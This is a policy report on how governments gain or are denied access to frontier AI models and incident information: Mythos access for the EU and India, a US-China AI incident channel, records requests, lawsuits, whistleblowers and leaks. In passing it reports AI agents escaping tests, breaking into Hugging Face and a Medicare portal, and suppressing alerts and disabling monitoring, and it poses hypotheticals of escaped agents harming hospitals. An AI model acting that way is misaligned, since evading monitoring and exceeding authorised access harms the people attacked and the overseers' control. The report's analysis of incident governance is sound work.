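| A Chinese think tank | Spring 2026 | Anthropic refused at once |

By May 7, Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos. Spokesman Thomas Regnier said the company had to be transparent and give the Commission guarantees, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office, European businesses and governments. Joachim Nagel,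 president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have Mythos so that competition would be fair, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos around June 1, but the two sides still had to agree on how the EU would keep the model secure (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). On June 12, the White House banned all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

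The ban made no exception for allies. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, lobbied for one, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Washington had lifted the ban by July 14.

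ENISA got Mythos five months after Anthropic announced it, but got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission's powers over model providers under the AI Act took effect on August 2, between the two events, but the Commission has not said whether they made a difference. Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use those powers to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But OpenAI had volunteered its earlier model in May, before it faced any such pressure, and Anthropic could not serve foreign users while the American ban lasted.

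Reports about India's access conflict. In June, The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that CERT-In and other Indian agencies were understood to have received access. On July 3, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said his government was still negotiating with the Americans, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Either the first report was premature or the June ban had ended that access. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes access for tests on limited data in an isolated environment.

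AISI was assessing Mythos, whereas ENISA and CERT-In wanted to use it mainly to find weaknesses in software. An agency that uses a model this way learns something about the model's abilities, but not necessarily how it behaves without safeguards or what its developer found in testing.

The U.S. government may now have a say in who gets access to restricted models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC reported in July that lists of partners for these models would need government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called companies' participation "voluntary".

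### What excluded states say

Chinese officials have repeatedly objected to how Western governments organise AI cooperation. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was not "the exclusive domain of major powers", as translated in *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026) by the state-run newspaper Global Times. In July, her colleague Lin Jian opposed "drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to the same newspaper's *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026).

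In August, Lin complained more specifically about a reported US plan to tell countries in its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also join duplicative initiatives (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). He said countries had the right to choose their own partners.

China has proposed wider bodies. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based there (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance. Spokesman Guo Jiakun argues that no country or company can find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, 2026, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*).

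None of these statements mentions the institutes' network, the British tests or Mythos. They concern who sets the rules and who may buy the technology, so it would be a guess to say that Beijing regards the network as hostile. Anthropic's refusal to give the think tank access to Mythos is no better evidence of Beijing's view. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, relaying the New York Times, describes an approach by one representative, who may not have been acting for the government. China has also not offered to open its own files to other members of the bodies it proposes. Its rules on AI filings contain no clause on sharing with foreign regulators, and it discusses AI incidents with Washington in separate talks.

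India has mostly sought access. In April it asked for "equitable" access to Mythos for its companies, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, and officials worried about power grids, telecoms and banks. While India waited, CERT-In tested systems with other models. Krishnan estimated that these could do 60% to 70% of the work, though *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) instead gives the figure as a share of Mythos's capabilities. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government also began planning domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the June ban.

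Analysts make broader claims than the governments do. RUSI sees decisions about access moving from open politics into national security. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) concluded in June that mixed signals from Washington were giving allies "the jitters". British lobbying and the Commission's complaint are consistent with this, but neither Britain nor the Commission has given up American models.

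### The case for sharing only with allies

A detailed account of how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network would help criminals as well as defenders, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The White House cited national security when it stopped CAISI's reports, but AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre still published the result and advice on how to respond.

Trust matters even more when a developer hands over a model with its safeguards off. The recipient could lose the model or use it for attacks, so Anthropic made its new Glasswing partners meet security requirements first. But this trust doesn't depend on an alliance. Anthropic was prepared to include organisations in India, which is outside the network, while the June ban applied equally to Britain and China.

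Members of a small group can also agree on common methods, which makes their results comparable. Several other national institutes use AISI's testing software, Inspect, which helps with this. But Inspect is open source, so any excluded state can download it and test the same way.

### The case against

AI agents can intrude on systems in any country, whatever its alliances. Australia belongs to both the institutes' network and Five Eyes, but it was OpenAI that told it about the agents in the Medicare portal. About two weeks later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed an intrusion into a government website, apparently the same one. A country with fewer allies and no contacts at OpenAI might have learned of an intrusion much later.

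If an AI agent disrupted a hospital in Mumbai and the developer reported the incident to the AI Office, India might not be told, even though it is the only government that can protect the hospital's patients. The AI Office is free to warn India but has no duty to, and joining the network wouldn't give India a right to a warning.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They said the registry should eventually be public. Days earlier, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act may be sufficient for the EU, but it wouldn't help institutions elsewhere, such as the hospital in Mumbai.

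Critics also expect secrecy to cause suspicion. A Chinese planner who knows that AISI gets models without safeguards, and that part of GCHQ uses AISI's results, might assume that the tests also help British spies. This is plausible, but no Chinese official says so in the statements above. There is better evidence for another drawback, that governments denied access start building substitutes, as India did.

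In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes connecting the network to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. The two could then agree on what to measure and how. This would give excluded states a say in the methods without giving them access to models or confidential files, which avoids most of the security objections. However, those states would still not be told about incidents.

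Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker because AISI belongs to neither AI superpower. Burnham has made the same case. The 17 days without new models weaken it, because a broker whose access depends on the United States can't promise anything to India or China. Britain will have a chance to try in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes India and China. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda and wants a single set of global principles, but Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

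## The AI incident channel between the United States and China

China is outside the allies' testing network, but it negotiates with the United States directly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Either government could use it to warn its rival about a failure before the public hears of it.

### What the two governments agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The two countries had not held official talks on AI safety for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

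On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first conversation on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to UDN's *陸商務部：中美第8輪經貿磋商達成多項共識 就AI議題首次對話*.

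Trump and Xi then held a summit in Washington, and each government published a list of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times quotes it in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh of eight points.

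| | American text | Chinese text (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US AI dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |

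The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This probably makes little practical difference, because Trump uses the new term for AI in general. But an official who took it literally could argue that an ordinary chatbot's failure was an AI incident, not an SI incident.

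Both texts promise a communication channel, whereas Bessent had proposed a notification system. This difference matters more, because a telephone line is a communication channel even if neither side has a duty to call. On October 3, a week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described notification as something the United States was going to propose.

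### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) added that each country would send alerts about its own models, and that Bessent did not say when the channel would start or how officials would handle the alerts.

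The September texts neither mention promptness nor limit the channel to serious incidents. Both ideas come from the American side, so treating them as Chinese commitments would be premature.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

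Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's remarks, as Xinhua reported them, were about human control in general and did not mention the military. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

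Neither government can learn anything about the other's models from these announcements. Each might learn something from an exchange between officials, and UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed November 27 as the date of the next AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what resulted from it.

### What the announcements leave open

Neither government has named the office that will run the channel. Bessent and He lead the talks, but the US Treasury doesn't receive AI incident reports, and He's trade negotiators probably don't either. Keeping the channel within the trade consultations also ties it to a truce that expires in January. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI warnings might stop speaking to each other.

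It is also unclear which incidents would trigger a message or what the message would contain, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts who spoke to the US-funded broadcaster VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The table gives estimates of whether four incidents would activate each of these two triggers and the one in Bessent's September proposal.

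| Incident | Possible threat to national security (Bessent) | Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent shuts down a hospital by accident | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer but never leaves the laboratory | Perhaps | No | No |
| Police stop criminals who used a chatbot to plan a biological attack | Yes | No | No |

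Triolo offered his trigger as an example, so he might well accept others. Bessent seems to want a broad list. In September he told CNBC that he hoped to discuss protocols for runaway agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. But his national security test depends on judgement, and an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could decide that an incident did not meet it.

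The treaty on nuclear accidents specifies what a notice must contain, but neither September text does this for AI incidents. A short but useful warning could give the time of the incident, the addresses of the servers an agent used and the kind of system it attacked, so that the other country could search for intrusions. The sender would not have to reveal how the model worked or how well it scored on tests.

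Even a short notice could do damage if it described an unpatched software flaw, because the recipient's own hackers could exploit it. If the recipient classified the notice to protect it, officials might struggle to warn the hospitals and companies that needed the information. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Neither side has published rules for doing so.

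### Triolo's two conditions

Triolo argues that each government first needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects this work to require dedicated technical staff, who could work at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

The order matters because a government can't pass on what it doesn't know. It might hear about an incident from a victim, a journalist or a company that volunteers the information, so a channel could carry some warnings even if developers had no duty to report. But if Washington sent no warnings for a year, Beijing could not tell whether American developers had kept their models under control or had not told their government about incidents.

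By this standard, the United States is less prepared than China for some incidents, because individual states set its reporting duties while China has national rules for many cybersecurity incidents. Neither country's rules reliably cover a near miss inside a laboratory.

The shared threshold would be hard to derive from existing law. American officials would not want reports of the political content that Chinese guidance counts as a serious incident, and California's definition would probably leave out most of the incidents of 2026. A workable threshold might instead require that a model acted outside the systems its developer had authorised and reached a system in the other country. Engineers can check both facts fairly quickly. This threshold would cover the most urgent cases but leave out escapes that had not yet crossed a border.

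### From an American developer to Beijing

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased agent that gets onto the internet and disables patient monitors at a hospital in Chengdu. Several patients are injured.

1. The developer must report the incident to Cal OES, because people suffered injuries. If patients are still in danger, it must also alert an authority such as the FBI more quickly.
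2. Cal OES may send the report to the federal government but doesn't have to.
3. The federal government may warn Beijing through the new channel. Neither September text requires this, and no federal law appears to.
4. Chinese officials have to get the warning to Chengdu. How they would do so depends on arrangements that China has not published.

The legal duty therefore ends at Cal OES or the FBI. Even if each of the first three steps independently had an 80% chance, a warning would reach Beijing only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%).

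Beijing would probably already know about the failure, because the hospital would have reported it, but it would not know the cause. Investigators who traced the attack to American servers might suspect American intelligence, and Washington could correct them with a prompt message. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and this kind could do the most harm.

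A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also claim that a company had lost control of a model, so Chinese officials would want server addresses and times to compare with the hospital's logs.

### From a Chinese developer to Washington

Now suppose an agent escapes from a test in Hangzhou and changes the settings at a water utility in Ohio before staff disconnect it.

If this counts as a relatively serious cybersecurity incident, the company must tell the provincial CAC office within four hours, even if nobody in Ohio falls ill. But it may not count, because the damage is to someone else's network in another country. China's guide to incidents at generative AI services may not apply either, since the agent was still in testing and the public had never used it.

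The provincial office belongs to a national system, so no state government would have to choose to share the report with a federal one. CAC would still have to pass it to whoever runs the channel, and those officials would have to decide whether to contact Washington. No public rule appears to require either step. The officials could also withhold the technical details as state secrets.

China's Data Security Law would make it risky for the company to bypass its government and send the agent's logs to the FBI. It could more safely telephone the utility, as long as it didn't send the logs. American developers have more freedom to warn foreign governments directly, as OpenAI did with Australia. The channel would therefore be more valuable to Washington than to Beijing, because Washington has fewer other ways to hear from the other country's developers.

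### How much to expect from the channel

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to protect what they know.

Events since then support part of his argument. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. After the meeting, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to a CBS News report cited in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan said Washington seemed to want the two countries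 to manage risks together while it kept its technological lead. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). If Chinese officials share that suspicion, they may see a request for incident details as an attempt to learn about Chinese models.

Other experts accept that the rivalry will continue and see that as a reason to talk. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in September that dialogue could not end strategic competition but could help the two countries manage shared risks and keep competition from turning into a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also calls for regular communication between Washington and Beijing. Officials who had already used the channel for minor matters would know whom to call and could more easily judge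 whether an urgent message was genuine. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". The two countries could begin with the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI has already published a technical report on it and the United States would reveal few secrets by discussing it.

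## Leaks, records requests, court cases and whistleblowers

Foreign governments also learn things that no regulator chose to tell them, because journalists request files, state attorneys general sue, employees talk and hackers steal data. If the press publishes the information, excluded states can read it as easily as allies can.

### Asking the EU for a file

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to documents that EU institutions hold, including documents that companies sent them. Officials have 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15. If they refuse, the applicant can ask the Commission to review the decision, then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

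A foreign ministry outside the EU can't request European Commission documents in its own name. In December 2024 the Commission limited requests to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in a member state, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. A ministry in Nairobi would need a journalist or a law firm in the EU to make the request on its behalf.

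The European Commission can refuse requests for documents on several grounds. The table shows four of them, each as a share of all the exceptions the Commission applied in 2025. The figures come from its report *The application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026).

| Exception | First reply | After review | Can a public interest outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 54.6% | 42.8% | No |
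| Commercial interests | 13.9% | 8.9% | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | 8.0% | 21.5% | Yes |
| International relations | 5.6% | 4.2% | No |

In their first replies, officials released 28.5% of the requested documents in full and 48.7% in part. Those figures cover requests on every subject the Commission handles, so they would be a poor guide to the chances of obtaining a Model Report.

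The closest precedent is a journalist's request in September 2023 for the social media platform X's report on the risks of its service, which the company had filed two weeks earlier under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission refused without assessing the document individually. It presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and, later, that it would also harm the Commission's investigation of X. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found that this was maladministration, but the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to release anything. More than 31 months after his request, the journalist had only the redacted version that X itself had published.

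Someone who asked for a Model Report would have a weaker case. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the platforms' legal duty to publish their risk reports, and the AI Act contains no such duty for Model Reports. The Commission also argued that disclosure would damage its dialogue with companies. The Ombudsman replied that platforms have to cooperate by law. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, so the Commission's argument would be stronger for AI. An applicant could still cite her finding that the public has a growing interest in the risks of online services, partly because companies are developing AI tools so quickly.

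The Commission now has a standing list of documents it presumes to be confidential. Privacy International objects that the list includes Digital Services Act proceedings, although no court had approved this. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the Commission has already used the presumption to withhold its correspondence with the Romanian authorities about an election. It could treat AI Act investigations the same way, and messages between the AI Office and a foreign regulator could be just as hard to obtain.

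The known requests about general-purpose AI have been for other kinds of documents. In December 2025, a researcher asked the AI Office who had helped draft the Code of Practice and what they had submitted. The office missed its extended deadline and asked the researcher to choose 15 documents. Pouré, in *Meetings with Mistral AI*, asked for emails and minutes from the Commission's meetings with the French developer. An earlier European Ombudsman case concerned a request for the trade department's papers on the proposed AI Act. The Commission took about four months to answer, then released three of 14 documents in full and withheld some of the rest to protect international relations. Papers like these could help a foreign government understand how the EU made its rules, but nobody appears to have obtained a Model Report or an incident report this way.

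### American records laws

Foreigners can request records under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but US intelligence agencies may not answer requests from foreign governments or their representatives. That restriction doesn't cover CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, so the Kenyan embassy could request its records. The embassy would probably learn little about particular models, because the law exempts classified information and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the commercial exemption no longer requires showing that disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm.

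Some states answer public records requests only from their own residents. California and Illinois fully exempt their AI incident reports and internal-use summaries from disclosure. Requests are more likely to produce an agency's own emails and schedules, which might show that it was months behind in reading the reports.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

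*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. That figure is the most useful detail for a foreign government, because outsiders can trace only a handful of the incidents closely, and a ministry that had counted the published cases would have greatly underestimated the total. The office also alleges access to government databases containing sensitive health information, which may refer to the Australian Medicare portal.

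No court has tested these claims, and Bonta benefits from a high count. His office describes the 80 events both as cyber incidents and as losses of control, but an agent can escape a test without attacking anyone. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

Some of the complaint repeats what OpenAI had already published. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He had subpoenaed the company in September, but the complaint says it sent little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

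Bonta may get more through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. Judges often order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential, so most of this material becomes public only if someone uses it in open court. Testimony is more credible than a press release because witnesses can be prosecuted for lying, but each side's lawyers choose the passages that help their client.

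Discovery is also slow. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he had written on Sam Altman's conduct as chief executive. This was almost two years after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman. The testimony helped outsiders understand how the company was run, but it came too late to serve as a warning.

A foreign government can sometimes use American discovery to get a company's documents. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal court may order a company in its district to produce documents for a case before a foreign tribunal. A foreign regulator deciding a case against OpenAI could request such an order, although the judge could refuse or narrow the request.

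### Hearings and parliamentary questions

Parliaments can act faster than courts. Australia's hearing on the Medicare portal took place 26 days after OpenAI told the government about it.

Getting answers from a foreign company is harder. In May 2026, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP. IAPP reported that the company later sent a representative, who said it welcomed "constructive conversations" with the AI Office and would keep working with the American government. These assurances do little to help a government learn what a model can do.

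Officials are more likely to answer precisely when the question is precise. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the AI Office's staff numbers when asked about its capacity to enforce the rules, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A foreign government could use these numbers to estimate how many files the office can examine.

### Leaks to the press

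On June 1, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access to Mythos. The European Commission confirmed the same day that it had held several productive meetings with Anthropic about possible access, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026).

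The leaked information about Anthropic's offer was correct. A reader could easily have expected access within days, but ENISA was not known to be testing a Mythos model until September.

An earlier leak was more useful. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* quoted a source who thought any EU access would probably need US government approval. An Indian official who read this would have known to approach Washington as well as Anthropic. Both leaks came from people who knew about the negotiations, and neither revealed what Anthropic had told a regulator about the model's dangers.

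### Employees who speak out

California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. It protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and some people inside the company. An employee who went to a foreign ministry or a newspaper would have to rely on other laws for protection.

Under SB 53, if an employee shows that retaliation contributed to the company's treatment of them, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).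 A contractor who ran the tests could be the first to notice an escape and have no protection under the law for reporting it.

New York's Attorney General has also asked people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

An insider at a Californian company can also report directly to the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models. They can stay anonymous, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) reported the launch in November 2025. Members of the public can use the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but must give their name and contact details.

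The AI Office should tell whistleblowers what it has done about their reports within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, though this would be hard to enforce for an employee in San Francisco. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. Other governments could learn from such a disclosure about a problem that the AI Office had kept confidential.

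Disclosures by insiders have so far revealed more about companies than about their models. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms, which left little doubt that the report was accurate. Foreign officials learned from it why former employees had said so little, but not what dangers they might have described.

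### Regulators' files as a target for spies

If a regulator keeps copies of ten developers' files, a spy can steal all ten by breaking into the regulator instead of ten separate companies. Suppose the regulator and each company independently have a 5% chance of being broken into each year. The regulator's copies nearly double the chance that a given developer's file is stolen, from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). They also raise the chance that all ten files are stolen in one year from almost zero to about 5%. Each foreign regulator that receives copies under a confidentiality arrangement is another place they can be stolen from.

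Hackers have already stolen companies' files from an EU regulator. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack, and Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had accessed documents from their application for a Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the stolen material appeared online the next month. The agency said that, before publishing it, someone had altered correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese and Russian spies had targeted the agency.

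AI could make such thefts cheaper, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 attack on an undefended simulated network suggests.

The Commission has published some safeguards for the AI Office's work. Under the rules on evaluations and proceedings, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, outside experts who test models must maintain suitable security measures. If the Commission brings a case against a developer, only named outside advisers may read the unredacted file, and the Commission can require them to read it on its premises. Companies must normally send documents electronically with a qualified signature, which helps establish who sent a file and whether anyone has changed it but does not prevent someone who steals the file from reading it.

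The same rules could make the Commission a more attractive target. When it evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code and weights, and require the company to switch off logging of the testers' activity. That keeps the tests confidential, but the company might then not notice an intruder using the Commission's access.

Cal OES does not appear to have published its technical safeguards. SB 53 requires the agency to take "all necessary precautions" to protect the internal-use summaries from unauthorised access, but the text at Counsel Stack has no similar sentence about incident reports. The official reporting system was late, and Mondaq's guide for company lawyers told developers to use the contact details on the Cal OES website in the meantime, so some early reports may have arrived by less secure means.

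### Using leaked material

The altered vaccine documents show why a ministry should be wary of a leaked Model Report. Most of the file could be genuine, with one test result changed to make a developer look reckless or a rival country look harmless. A genuine page can also mislead on its own, for example if it gives a hacking score but omits that the testers had removed the model's safeguards.

Leaked files also go out of date quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than the model it replaced that summer, so a ministry that obtained a confidential file on the older model in August would have badly underestimated what the company could build.

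Quoting a leak can expose its source. Suppose a developer deliberately puts a score of 61.3% in the AI Office's copy of a report and 61.4% in an outside auditor's copy. If a foreign minister then quotes 61.3% in a speech, the developer knows which copy leaked. Even if the copies were identical, quoting a detail that only five people had seen would put all five under suspicion.

A careful ministry would therefore use the leak to decide what to check. If the document said an open model helped with nerve agents, the ministry could download the model, run its own test and publish that result. It can't do this with a secret model, but it could ask the developer or a friendly testing institute a narrow question about the same risk.

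The ministry would also have to consider its relations with the regulator that lost the file. A government caught using a stolen Model Report would have trouble convincing the Commission that it could guarantee the confidentiality that Article 78 requires.

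## How disclosure can reassure a rival and reveal capabilities

A stolen Model Report can hurt the company that wrote it, because information that reassures one reader can help another copy or attack the model. Developers and governments face the same problem when they share information deliberately. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in arms control, where a state has to convince a rival that it is keeping a promise without revealing its weaknesses.

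### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Such an agreement could keep the same balance of power at lower cost, and its rarity is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

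Monitoring must therefore make cheating unattractive without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Suppose a state would sign only if inspections gave it at least a 60% chance of catching a violation, and its rival could safely accept inspections that raised that chance to as much as 70%. They could agree on any level from 60% to 70%. If the rival kept other secrets at the same sites, its safe limit might fall to 40%, and no agreement would satisfy both.

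In the model, a state that cheats succeeds in building the weapon in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. The state loses the rewards of the agreement if it is detected or if it succeeds, since a finished weapon soon becomes known, so its chance of losing them is λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ at 10%, raising τ from 20% to 70% would raise that chance from 28% to 73%. If monitoring exposed no weaknesses, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring, short of perfect, that made an agreement work.

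Monitoring has to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, so Coe and Vaynman attribute its obstruction of weapons inspectors to fear of what the United States would do with the information.

### How well the model fits AI

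No treaty limits AI models, so a safety filing has a different purpose from an arms inspection. It should show that a developer has its models under control, which a rival may want as much as the developer's own government does. What a filing reveals can also help the state that reveals it, which makes the problem milder in this respect than in Coe and Vaynman's account, where monitoring never has that benefit. For example, if a Chinese laboratory learned from an American report how to keep agents inside a test environment, American hospitals would be safer from escaped agents too.

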